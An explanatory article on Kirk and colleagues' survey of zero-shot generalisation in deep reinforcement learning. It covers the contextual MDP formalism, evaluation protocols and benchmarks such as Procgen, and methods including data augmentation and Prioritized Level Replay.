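# Kirk et al.'s Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning

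## The survey and its definition of the problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, and in deep reinforcement learning that rule is a neural network. Zero-shot generalisation is a policy's ability to do well in situations that did not occur in training, without any further training in them.

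For years, reinforcement learning researchers hardly measured generalisation. On popular benchmarks, such as a set of Atari video games and the simulated robots of the MuJoCo physics engine, they scored a policy in the same environment in which it had trained, so a high score could reflect either a skill or a memorised sequence of moves. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) showed how misleading such scores can be in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on games with a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as the Atari benchmark does. Every episode began at the first level, and finishing one level led to the next. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers then picked levels at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games' levels in general.

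*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the problem a common definition and reviewed the existing test environments and methods. Robert Kirk of University College London led the work and wrote the manuscript. Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel, also at UCL, advised, and Amy Zhang, of the University of California, Berkeley and Meta AI, wrote parts of the formal sections. The first version, from 2021, had only "Generalisation" in its title, which became "Zero-shot Generalisation" by the time the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the survey in January 2023. The new label is more accurate because older work often used "generalisation" to mean coping with new states inside a single environment.

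The survey does not cover generalisation to new opponents or team-mates, because methods for that problem exploit the fact that the variation comes from other players. It also omits theoretical work. The zero-shot condition rules out every method that trains further in the test environment or uses data from it, which excludes much of meta-learning (training agents to learn new tasks quickly). Kirk and colleagues defend this condition with a safety argument about auditing a policy once, and also on practical grounds. They argue that current algorithms need too much experience, and make too many dangerous mistakes, to learn from scratch in the real world. Developers will therefore train in simulation or on recorded data, and the policy has to be reasonably good as soon as it is deployed.

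### From one environment to a family of environments

The standard description of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function $R$, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. For tasks with no natural end, researchers either cap the number of steps or give later rewards less weight.

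Often the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, instead of the state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this by adding a set of observations $O$ and an observation function $\phi$ that maps each state to an observation.

None of this represents "a level the agent has not seen". Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced a way to do so in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, using the example of a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device. The site may not know these facts, but they stay the same during a visit. Hallak and colleagues called a set of such facts a context, and defined a contextual MDP as a function from contexts to MDPs that all have the same states and actions.

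Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, rewrote the idea so that the context is one component of the state, and the survey adopts their version:

$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s'|c), p(c))$$

Here $C$ is the set of contexts and $p(c)$ is the probability of each. $S'$ is the set of underlying states, which describe everything about the situation except the context, and $p(s'|c)$ is the probability that an episode in context $c$ starts in underlying state $s'$. The full state is the pair $(s', c)$. Rewards, transitions and observations may all depend on both $s'$ and $c$, so the context can change everything about the environment except the set of actions. The context differs from other state variables because it must stay constant within an episode, so the probability of moving from a state with one context to a state with another is zero.

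Under the survey's definition, the agent may or may not observe the context. A self-driving car, for example, is given its destination, which determines what counts as success, but it may have to infer how slippery the road is. *When to ASK* (2026), a paper on language assistance for uncertain agents, points out that when the context is hidden, two contexts can produce the same observation, so the policy cannot always distinguish them.

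Hallak and colleagues had argued against putting the context into the state. No transition links two contexts, so the result is one large MDP made up of unconnected parts, and they thought that a learner treating it as a single MDP would generalise worse. This is a fair objection to a learning algorithm, but it matters less for the survey, which uses the definition to state problems and leaves open how an algorithm represents them.

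### Zero-shot policy transfer

Kirk et al. separate training from testing by taking a subset $C'$ of the contexts, discarding the rest and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. If three contexts have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, keeping the first two changes their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. The result, $\mathcal{M}|_{C'}$, is also a contextual MDP. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ in it, $\mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C'})$, is the policy's return averaged over the remaining contexts, weighted by their rescaled probabilities.

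A zero-shot policy transfer problem consists of a contextual MDP, a set of training contexts $C_{train}$ and a set of testing contexts $C_{test}$. The learning algorithm can train for at most $N_s$ steps and $N_e$ episodes in the training contexts, and must produce a policy that maximises expected return in the testing contexts. In one variant, the algorithm may control the training distribution, for example by returning more often to contexts where the agent does badly, as long as it samples only from $C_{train}$.

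Procgen, the suite of 16 games that Cobbe and colleagues published, shows what the symbols stand for. Each game generates its levels from random seeds, and each game is a separate contextual MDP. In CoinRun, a game about running and jumping towards a coin, they come out like this:

| Symbol | Meaning | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| $c$, $C$ | context, set of contexts | a level's seed; all seeds |
| $S'$ | underlying states | positions of the character, obstacles and coin |
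| $A$ | actions | 15 discrete controls |
| $O$, $\phi$ | observations, observation function | colour images of 64 by 64 pixels; the code that draws them |
| $T$ | transitions | the game's rules, with no randomness |
| $R$ | reward | what the game pays for reaching the coin |
| $p(s' \mid c)$ | starting states | the opening layout that the seed determines |
| $p(c)$ | context distribution | uniform |
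| $C_{train}$ | training contexts | 200 seeds |
| $C_{test}$ | testing contexts | all seeds |
| $N_s$, $N_e$ | training budget | 25 million steps; no limit on episodes |

The test set includes the 200 training levels, but they are a negligible share of it. The survey uses these numbers as its running example, and *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that they are common practice. Cobbe and colleagues recommended 200 levels and 25 million steps for the easy setting of the games, which takes less compute than their default, the hard setting, with 500 levels and 200 million steps. Even 500 levels is few, since agents in some games needed as many as 10,000 training levels in their experiments before they scored as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

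Much of this framework existed before 2021. Kirk and colleagues' main addition was to let training and testing contexts differ. Hallak and colleagues did not separate the two, and Ghosh and colleagues considered only training on a sample of contexts and testing on the full distribution. The survey allows any two subsets of contexts for training and testing, so the same definition covers both new levels of a familiar game and a robot trained in simulation, then tested in a real kitchen. It also specifies whether the agent observes the context, who controls the training distribution and what kind of policy is allowed.

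### The generalisation gap

The obvious way to compare two algorithms is by their return in the testing contexts. Researchers often report a second number as well, the generalisation gap:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J_{train}(\pi) - J_{test}(\pi)$$

Here $J_{train}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in the training contexts and $J_{test}(\pi)$ its expected return in the testing contexts.

An algorithm with a better test score can have a larger generalisation gap, the drop in score from training to testing. In an invented example, algorithm A scores 9.0 in training and 7.0 in testing, a gap of 2.0, while algorithm B scores 6.5 and 6.2, a gap of 0.3. A does better on the test, but Kirk and colleagues would sometimes choose B. Reinforcement learning benchmarks seldom resemble the tasks people eventually want done, and small changes in the task or the settings can change scores a lot. Someone about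 to use the policy in a new environment may care most that it performs about as well there as it did in training.

B would come out ahead if the new place were harsher than the test and made both drops one and a half times as large. A would then fall by 3.0, to 6.0, and B by 0.45, to 6.05. So B is the better choice only if conditions get considerably worse than in the test and the drops grow in roughly this way. The definition doesn't guarantee that the drops will grow like this.

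An algorithm can also have a small gap without performing well. A policy that acts at random does equally badly, on average, on training and test levels, so its gap is about zero. Cobbe and colleagues found that some Procgen games showed small gaps only because training and test scores were both poor. If the reward functions differ between training and testing, the difference between the two scores may also be meaningless. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend comparing algorithms on test performance in specific kinds of environment and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to break ties.

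### Why the policy may use memory

The survey's definition lets a policy base its action on the whole history of the episode. The history helps when the context is hidden, since a robot that slips on its first step has learned something about the floor. Ghosh and colleagues found a less obvious reason to use the history, which applies even when every observation contains all the information the agent needs.

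Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure unambiguously. In the zoos where it trains, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so map-reading is the best strategy and standard training will find it. In new zoos the robot will misread some maps. If map-reading succeeds less than 95% of the time there, peeking would have been better, even though it wasn't the best choice in any training zoo.

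A limited set of training contexts leaves many possible environments consistent with the agent's experience. Ghosh and colleagues assign a probability to each. A test episode is then equivalent to drawing one of these environments and acting in it without knowing which was drawn. This is a POMDP in which the hidden information is what the agent doesn't know about its environment, and they call it the epistemic POMDP. They prove that if the initial probabilities are correct, a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in this POMDP. Since the best policy in a POMDP generally needs memory, so does the best policy for new contexts.

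They also ran a small experiment in which an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture, losing a point for each wrong guess and guessing again until it was right. A standard algorithm learned to keep repeating its first guess, which did no harm on the training pictures because that guess was always correct. An otherwise identical agent that ruled out its wrong guesses did better on new pictures.

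Suppose the agent gives "shirt" a probability of 0.8 and "coat" 0.2. If it always guesses "shirt", it has a 0.8 chance of losing nothing and a 0.2 chance of losing a point at every step until the episode ends. An agent with memory guesses "shirt", then "coat" if the first guess was wrong, and loses 0.2 points on average. An agent without memory does best to guess at random. If it guesses the correct label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ at each step, it makes $1/\pi(y) - 1$ wrong guesses on average. The expected number of wrong guesses over all labels is lowest when the guessing probabilities are proportional to the square roots of $p(y)$, the probabilities the agent gives the labels. In this example, the agent should guess "shirt" two-thirds of the time, and it loses 0.8 points on average, four times as many as the agent with memory.

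Cobbe and colleagues designed the Procgen games to need very little memory, and an agent with unlimited training levels may do fine without it. The need for memory that Ghosh and colleagues describe comes from having few training levels, and it disappears if a single policy is optimal in every environment consistent with the training data. It is harder to say how severe the need is in practice. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on only 50 levels of the Procgen game Maze, its score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's. This fits their account but would also fit ordinary overfitting.

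The objective measures the return within single episodes, so what a policy with memory learns about a test level can help only if the policy uses it before that episode ends.

### Can one policy be right everywhere?

A test of generalisation is fair only if some policy could pass it. In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) therefore proposed the rule that a benchmark should have one policy that is optimal in every training and testing environment. Reinforcement learning can easily violate this rule, whereas image classification satisfies the equivalent rule automatically, since a picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog in dimmer light.

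Irpan and Song's example is a simulated robot whose gravity varies from one environment to the next. The observations contain only the position and speed of each joint. Gravity affects acceleration, which a single observation doesn't reveal, so a policy that sees only the current observation must act the same way in high and low gravity, even though the best actions differ. It can do well on average, but it cannot be optimal in both. The designer can fix this by adding the value of gravity to the observations or by letting the policy infer gravity from the history of the episode.

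Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives an even simpler example. The context and the action can each be 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ. If the context is hidden and both values are equally likely, no policy can average more than half a point on the first step. Memory can't help in a one-step episode, but in a longer one, a policy that remembers its first reward can choose correctly from the second step on.

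This is why Kirk and colleagues insist that the policy usually has to receive some indication of its goal when the reward function varies. Without one, a poor score may only mean that the designer withheld necessary information. The definition of zero-shot policy transfer does not include the principle, and a policy with the best average performance exists whether or not the principle holds. When rewards vary, the principle is often difficult or impossible to verify.

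Even when a benchmark satisfies the principle, training may not find the ideal policy. The zookeeper's map is correct in every zoo, so the ideal policy exists, but the robot has not seen enough maps to learn it.

### Too general to promise anything

Kirk and colleagues concede that their definition is too broad to support guarantees. They think it almost certainly impossible to prove anything about learning from the structure of a contextual MDP alone. They give no proof of this, but a simple example shows the difficulty. In a game with two buttons, the left one could give the reward in every training level and the right one in every testing level, with nothing on the screen to mark the difference. This game is a valid contextual MDP, and good performance in training predicts failure in testing. An algorithm with a built-in preference for switching buttons would succeed here but fail in games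 where the left button kept giving the reward. Kirk and colleagues conclude more generally that a method which improves generalisation in some settings may damage it in others.

Kirk et al. argue that researchers should add assumptions and state them. The most common assumption is that training and testing contexts come from the same distribution. This holds for Procgen, where the training levels are a random sample of all levels, but fails when a robot trained in simulation is used in the real world.

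Other assumptions concern the environment's structure. A block MDP assumes that a small set of hidden states produces a very large set of possible observations, and that each observation can come from only one hidden state. In a maze whose wallpaper changes, for example, a learner that discovers the hidden states can ignore the wallpaper. The theoretical limits on how much exploration it needs then depend on the number of hidden states instead of the number of possible images.

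A factored MDP splits the state into separate variables, each of which depends on only a few others. Ten on-off variables make 1,024 states, and a full transition table for one action has over a million entries. If the next value of each variable depends on just two of the ten, forty probabilities are enough. Factoring also helps generalisation, because an agent that has learned how each variable behaves has some basis for acting in a combination of values it has never met.

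This answer is reasonable, but it depends mostly on the designers of benchmarks and methods stating such assumptions. Kirk and colleagues remark that designers frequently leave them unstated, which makes it hard to know why a policy generalised.

A recent medical application shows how a stated assumption can improve a generalisation guarantee. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) models the treatment of metastatic prostate cancer as a contextual MDP in which the hidden context is the set of parameters that determine how a patient's disease responds. The paper derives a bound on how many sampled contexts suffice to learn a policy that generalises. One version of the bound depends exponentially on the length of the treatment. This exponential dependence disappears if a policy's expected result changes only gradually between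 similar patients. Whether real patients satisfy this assumption is a medical question, and a drug that stops working at a sharp threshold would make the assumption less plausible.

### Context since the survey

The definition remains in use. *NASimJax* (2026), a training framework for automated penetration testing (probing computer networks for weaknesses), explicitly takes its contextual POMDP from Hallak and colleagues and from the survey. Other papers have adjusted it. In *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the context determines where an episode starts and which actions the agent may take in each state, while the transitions stay fixed. In the survey's definition, the context can change the transitions but not the set of actions.

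Biedenkapp makes a more basic objection to treating context as a single signal that never changes. He distinguishes context imposed by the environment, such as gravity or the layout of a building, from context caused by the agent's own behaviour, such as a draining battery or a worn motor. The second kind drifts within an episode, and even the first can change suddenly, as when a robot steps off the pavement onto grass.

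The survey's definition can accommodate a draining battery by treating its charge as part of the underlying state. The charge is then no longer part of the context, and the definition separates training from testing only by context. To test how a policy copes with a battery that drains faster than any it trained with, a researcher has to make the drain rate part of the context.

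## How generalisation is tested

Kirk and colleagues split every benchmark into an environment and an evaluation protocol. The environment defines the possible levels, and the protocol sets which levels the agent trains on, which it is tested on and how much training it gets. A Procgen game with 100,000 training levels is therefore a much easier benchmark than the same game with one.

### What can vary

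The survey lists 55 environments and records which parts of the problem change from level to level.

| What varies | Example | Environments (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the walls of a maze stand in different places | 42 |
| Observation | the same robot arm appears under different lighting | 29 |
| Reward | the robot has to fetch a different object | 20 |
| Dynamics | the floor is more slippery | 19 |

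The counts add up to more than 55 because 34 of the environments vary more than one thing. No environment varies only the reward. Kirk and colleagues think the imbalance is largely due to engineering effort. Rearranging objects or repainting a background is easy, but varying the dynamics requires a simulator with adjustable physics, and varying the reward requires a way to tell the agent its new goal.

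Environments also differ in how much the researcher can control. In 21 of the 55, a random seed generates at least part of each level. In a seed-only environment the researcher can choose only the seed, whereas in a controllable environment the researcher can set individual features. Some features, such as friction or the number of enemies, have a natural order. Others, such as the colour scheme, don't, so a new colour scheme can't lie between two old ones.

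### Protocols for seed-only environments

With only seeds to choose from, the one real decision is how many levels to train on. Kirk and colleagues describe three options.

Training on one level and testing on all of them is the harshest test. A bad score would not be very informative, because a single level may not contain what the agent needs to learn, though a good score would be impressive. Kirk et al. found no seed-only benchmark that uses this test.

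Training on a small set of levels, as in the standard Procgen set-up, shows whether the agent learned the game or just those levels. Researchers can also repeat the test with training sets of different sizes to see how many levels an algorithm needs to generalise.

The most lenient option is to train on every level except a few held-out ones. This detects agents that have memorised sequences of moves, but otherwise it mostly measures how well the algorithm learns. Kirk and colleagues still want it to become the default throughout reinforcement learning, since it is stricter than testing an agent in the environment where it trained.

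Test scores can depend on how actions are chosen as well as on which levels are used. A policy usually gives each action a probability, and at test time the researcher can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared the two methods on the same trained policies in eight Procgen games. In Miner, sampling scored 5.93 on new levels, while always taking the most probable action scored 0.60, which is below the 1.17 scored by choosing buttons uniformly at random. In Fruitbot, taking the most probable action scored higher than sampling, so no fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other.

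These policies had trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual budget, and the difference should shrink as a policy becomes more certain of its actions. Keshari also read the released code of twelve Procgen projects. All eleven that tested on new levels sampled actions from the policy, which makes their scores easier to compare. Nine of them had no explicit setting for this, which means that few projects had visibly made a choice.

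The random score also helps interpret a generalisation gap. In Heist, more training raised the score on training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but the score on new levels did not change and was still indistinguishable from random play. The gap in that game therefore measures only what the agent learned about its training levels.

### Friction and gravity

Controllable environments allow much more specific tests. Suppose a robot trains with friction anywhere from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and also with gravity anywhere from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. On a graph of friction against gravity, the training levels form two sides of a square that meet at (1, 1). Kirk and colleagues use this example to distinguish three kinds of test:

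- Friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation, because the pair lies within the training set.
- Friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 is a new combination. The robot has met both values, but never at the same time.
- Friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values lie outside the ranges it trained on.

The survey's text mistakenly defines a new combination as a point outside the training set but inside its convex hull, the smallest shape that contains all the training points and every straight line between them. In this example the hull is the triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), where friction plus gravity is at least 1.5. At (0.5, 0.5) the sum is only 1, so the survey's own example of a new combination lies outside the hull and would count as extrapolation. The caption to the survey's diagram correctly defines a new combination as one that did not occur in training,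 although each of its values did.

The distinction is now also used outside games and robotics. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a study of language models trained by reinforcement learning, includes physics problems in which either a container rotates or the objects inside it spin. The models train on each motion separately, and one test combines the two. Other tests use harder versions of a familiar problem or a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as a path that repeats perfectly.

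Kirk and colleagues also rank the tests by difficulty. They expect interpolation along an ordered feature to be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve an unordered feature, then extrapolation along an ordered feature. They expect the hardest test to be a new value of an unordered feature, such as an enemy type absent from training. A test gets harder as more features fall outside their training range. It gets easier if there were more training levels or they covered a wider range, but more practice on the same levels helps only up to a point.

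Kirk et al. doubt that standard algorithms will extrapolate at all, since nothing in training determines the right behaviour. To extrapolate, a method would need a built-in assumption about how the world varies, experience from related environments, or a way to adapt during the episode.

### The trouble with seeds

The survey's main criticism of existing benchmarks is that seed-only environments can't support tests like these. When an agent does worse on new Procgen levels, the background, layout and obstacles have all changed together, so researchers can't tell from the score which change caused the drop. Researchers also can't easily ensure that a particular combination was missing from training. To find out whether a CoinRun agent is heading for the coin or just for the end of the level, they have to move the coin, which they can't do by choosing a different seed.

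Seeds are useful because a generator can produce more layouts than anyone could design by hand. Kirk and colleagues accept that generation is often the only good way to get a wide range of starting states, but they recommend combining generated features with controllable ones. Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, already does this by generating its floor plans and letting researchers choose their appearance. In MiniHack, researchers can specify as much of a dungeon as they like, and the generator fills in the rest.

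This seems the right compromise. Researchers can still use Procgen to show that one algorithm generalises better than another, but they need control over the levels to explain why.

Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, added that control to Procgen. They exposed more than 200 settings across the 16 games, including maze size, character speed and reward size, and each game step takes only about 10% longer to compute. They also found that some of Procgen's "easy" levels were harder than some of its "hard" ones. But they supplied no evaluation protocol, so in the survey's terms C-Procgen is an environment, not yet a benchmark. They warn that studies using different settings will be hard to compare.

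*Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026) makes the same complaint about Procgen and three similar suites. It instead uses CARL, a controllable collection of environments that the survey had already listed.

### Changing one thing at a time

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to vision, using a simple side-scrolling game with 93 adjustable settings. It defines 34 pairs of training and test conditions that differ in the picture but not in the physics or rewards, so any loss of performance must come from how the policy responds to the picture.

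With a standard algorithm, new backgrounds and changes in colour or lighting often sharply reduced the agent's success rate, while changes to the character's appearance reduced it much less. The survey's ranking would treat a new background and a new character as equally difficult, because both are new values of an unordered feature. The ranking is therefore only a rough guide, since difficulty also depends heavily on which feature changes.

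In several tests the agent kept moving forward but no longer completed the task. This failure may not be visible in the return, so Cherepanov and colleagues also report the distance travelled and the share of successful episodes. This is close to Kirk and colleagues' recommendation to score agents separately on several kinds of generalisation.

Tests that vary dynamics or rewards have also appeared. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) varies physical properties such as gravity and friction while the reward stays fixed. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 6,000 simulated buildings in which agents control heating and ventilation. One of its settings changes the climate and the building's construction but not the goal. Another changes only the reward, which no environment in the survey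 did. The reward may or may not penalise energy use, and the target temperature may be constant, depend on whether anyone is in the room, or vary at random.

The benchmark's reward setting is hard to test fairly, because a policy that faces a new energy penalty would have to be told about it or work it out from the rewards it receives. Taboga and colleagues say the observations include the target temperature in the tasks where it varies, but their list does not mention the energy penalty. The benchmark also has a setting in which the agent gains or loses controls between training and testing, for example going from 5 to 10. The survey's definition rules out this kind of change.

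### Where a world model breaks

Researchers can also test a single component of an agent in the same way. One such component is a world model, which learns to predict what will happen after each action and which an agent can use to plan. In principle, the model should still work in a new place where the same rules hold. Mesbah and Wu (2026) tested this in *Before We Adapt* by changing an environment's physical context, meaning its location and layout, while keeping its rules the same.

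Their environment is a grid with four rooms, each 13 cells wide, in which the agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. They trained two algorithms, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room for 100,000 steps. Each algorithm learned from three different kinds of observation: the agent's coordinates and direction, its direction and its distance from the nearest obstacle on each side, or all of these together. They repeated every combination with six random seeds. Then they froze the models and had them predict the result of every action from every free cell and direction in the other rooms. They report the error as

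$$G_c = \log_{10}\left(\frac{E_c}{\bar{E}_{train}}\right)$$

where $E_c$ is the prediction error in the new context and $\bar{E}_{train}$ the average error in the training room. A value of 1 means that the error is ten times as large.

Models that observed coordinates did worse in the new rooms, especially far outside the range of coordinates they had trained on. Those that observed distances did much better, and those that observed both fell in between.

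The rooms differ in both layout and location, so Mesbah and Wu also ran tests that changed only one of the two. In one test, they shifted the training room by 26 or 39 cells without changing anything inside it. The models that relied on coordinates still got worse, even though stepping forward works the same way after the shift. Success with distances is less impressive here, because a shift doesn't change any of the distances and the model receives the same inputs as in training. Mesbah and Wu call the distance observation an optimistic reference.

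Another test moved the obstacles but kept the room in place. A model given only coordinates has no information about the obstacles' new positions, so some of its errors were unavoidable.

TD-MPC learns its own internal representation of its observations. This could have solved the problem, but it did not do so reliably. Mesbah and Wu fitted linear readouts of the agent's position and direction in the training room, and these sometimes failed elsewhere. The experiment is small and measures prediction error instead of return, but it shows that a model can fail in a new place just because of how the observations describe that place, even when the rules stay the same.

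### Learning from recordings, and from few levels

Kirk and colleagues also asked for tests of offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. In healthcare, for instance, there may be no simulator to practise in. They suggested training on recordings from 200 Procgen levels and testing on the full distribution of levels.

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did almost exactly that, testing on 100 new levels. They also added WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a written description. New descriptions change the reward but not how the website works.

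On new Procgen levels, every offline method did worse than an ordinary agent that had practised in the game. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, did best among the offline methods. It beat the dedicated offline reinforcement learning algorithms even when half the recordings came from a player that scored half as well as the expert. On a single level with the same kind of mixed recordings, those algorithms had matched or beaten behavioural cloning in most games. Choosing a method by its results in one environment could therefore mean choosing the wrong one for new environments.

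Mediratta and colleagues also provided evidence on what the survey calls context efficiency, or how well an agent generalises from a limited number of training contexts. This differs from needing little experience overall. A household robot might spend a hundred hours in one home or one hour in each of a hundred homes, and the second option may be much harder to arrange. In the Procgen recordings, increasing the number of levels from 200 to as many as 100,000, with the total fixed at a million steps, clearly improved scores on new levels. Increasing the data from one million to ten million steps on the same 200 levels helped only slightly.

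Some of the improvement could come from better demonstrations rather than from the number of levels. The players that made the recordings had trained on as many levels as the recordings covered, so recordings of more levels may also have shown more general habits to imitate.

Generalisation from recordings depends on more than the number of levels they cover. Offline algorithms often deliberately underestimate the value of actions missing from the recordings, to avoid the risk of choosing them. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, studied this pessimism with a robot arm whose shoulder can be placed anywhere on a circle. The arm is trained at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested on the rest of the circle. Under idealised assumptions about the network, they proved that even extreme pessimism need not hurt generalisation if it is the same at all four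 positions. Much milder pessimism can ruin generalisation if it differs between them. The recordings determine where an algorithm is pessimistic, so two data sets with the same number of levels could lead to very different results.

### What is still missing

Researchers can now test most of what the survey found neglected, but usually only in separate benchmarks. KAGE-Bench isolates visual changes in one simple game, and Building2Building covers thousands of buildings but a single kind of task. Nobody has shown that an algorithm that performs well with new backgrounds in KAGE-Bench will also perform well with new climates in Building2Building. C-Procgen combines the variety and the controls, but it still lacks an agreed set of tests.

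Context efficiency, or how quickly an algorithm improves as it is trained on more levels, has not become a routine measure. Keshari used 200 training levels, as did Mediratta and colleagues in most of their experiments, and results from a single number of levels can't show that rate of improvement.

Most controllable features are physical or visual. Biedenkapp argues that agents will have to handle more abstract contexts too, such as the law. For example, a self-driving car that crosses from a stretch of German Autobahn with no general speed limit into a neighbouring country has to slow down, although the road and the car are the same.

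## Methods for improving generalisation

Kirk et al. group methods by the cause of poor generalisation they address. Some make the training levels more like the testing levels, while others help the policy handle the remaining differences. A smaller group addresses problems specific to reinforcement learning, such as training data that changes as the agent improves.

### Making training resemble testing

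Data augmentation alters observations the agent has already collected. If lighting will vary at test time, the developer can brighten and darken the recorded images and train the policy to act the same way on every version of an image. Domain randomisation varies the environment itself. For each episode, the simulator draws a new friction or object mass from a range that the developer hopes will include the real-world values.

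Both work best when the developer knows what will change, but they make learning harder as the variation grows. SECANT, one of the methods in the survey, avoids this difficulty by first training an expert on lightly altered images. A second network then learns to copy the expert's actions from heavily altered images, so it never has to discover good behaviour under difficult conditions.

Augmentation mostly helps with visual changes, because recolouring an image does not show the effect of different physics, such as a slippery floor. Equations for the physics make it possible to estimate that effect. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, train in a single context $c_0$ and estimate what would have happened in nearby ones. They assume that the agent observes the context, that rewards and transitions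 vary smoothly with it, and that the derivatives of both are known.

The Bellman equation defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows. Chapman and colleagues' context-enhanced version replaces the unknown rewards and transitions of a nearby context with straight-line estimates from $c_0$. When transitions have no randomness, each recorded step with next state $s'$ and reward $r$ yields an artificial step for a context $\Delta c$ away:

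$$\bar{s}' = s' + \frac{\partial T}{\partial c}\Delta c, \qquad \bar{r} = r + \left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial c} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial s'}\frac{\partial T}{\partial c}\right)\Delta c$$

In a one-dimensional version of Chapman and colleagues' simplest environment, the next state is $s' = s + a + c$ and the reward is $s'c$. An agent at 0 that takes action 1 in context 0.5 reaches 1.5 and earns 0.75. The formula estimates a reward of 0.95 for context 0.6, where the true reward is 0.96, and 1.15 for context 0.7, where the true reward is 1.19. Doubling the distance from context 0.5 quadruples the error, from 0.01 to 0.04. Chapman and colleagues prove that, under their smoothness conditions, the error in the estimated values also grows at most with the square of the distance, and they measured this rate in a small grid world.

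They then trained ten policies per method on several control tasks and averaged each policy's return over 64 episodes. They compared their method with ordinary training in the single context and with domain randomisation that had real access to nearby contexts, which they treat as an ideal. Their method roughly matched this ideal and mostly beat ordinary training. On a pendulum with a varying goal, it was sometimes much better than domain randomisation. But when a simulated cheetah had to run faster than 2.6, ordinary training did best.

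### Choosing levels by regret

Random variation can waste much of the agent's time. Blocks scattered over a grid rarely form anything like a maze, and some arrangements wall off the goal completely. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed that an algorithm should choose levels to suit the agent's current ability, which they called unsupervised environment design. Their criterion is regret:

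$$\text{regret}_c(\pi) = J_c(\pi^*_c) - J_c(\pi)$$

Here $J_c(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in the level with context $c$, and $\pi^*_c$ is the best policy for that level. Suppose that reaching the goal earns one point in three invented mazes:

| Maze | Best return | Policy's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Long corridors | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

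An algorithm that maximises regret picks the long corridors, whereas one that minimises return would pick the walled-off goal, where there is nothing to learn.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced a simple way to choose among existing levels. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks either a level the agent hasn't played or an old one to replay. After the agent plays the level, the algorithm scores it. The algorithm replays high-scoring levels more often, and the policy trains on the experience it collects in them.

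The original score, which Jiang and colleagues called learning potential, measures how badly the agent predicted its own future reward. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) connected the method to the theory of regret, and later versions use scores meant to approximate regret. In one of these versions, the policy trains only on replayed levels, and the agent plays new levels only to score them.

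The probability of replaying level $i$ depends on its rank by score and on $t_i$, the number of episodes since the agent last played it:

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\frac{t_i}{\sum_j t_j}$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how much the ranking matters, and $\rho$ controls how much the time since a level was last played matters. With $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, three levels ranked first, second and third that the agent last played 1, 2 and 7 episodes ago have replay probabilities of about 0.50, 0.27 and 0.23. By score alone, the third would get 0.18. The extra probability is useful because scores go out of date, and a level that was far too hard when last played may now be just within reach.

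Prioritized Level Replay significantly improved test returns in 10 of the 16 Procgen games, with the usual 200 levels and 25 million steps. Combining it with an image augmentation method raised test returns by 76% over the standard algorithm. Prioritized Level Replay is still in use, for example in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

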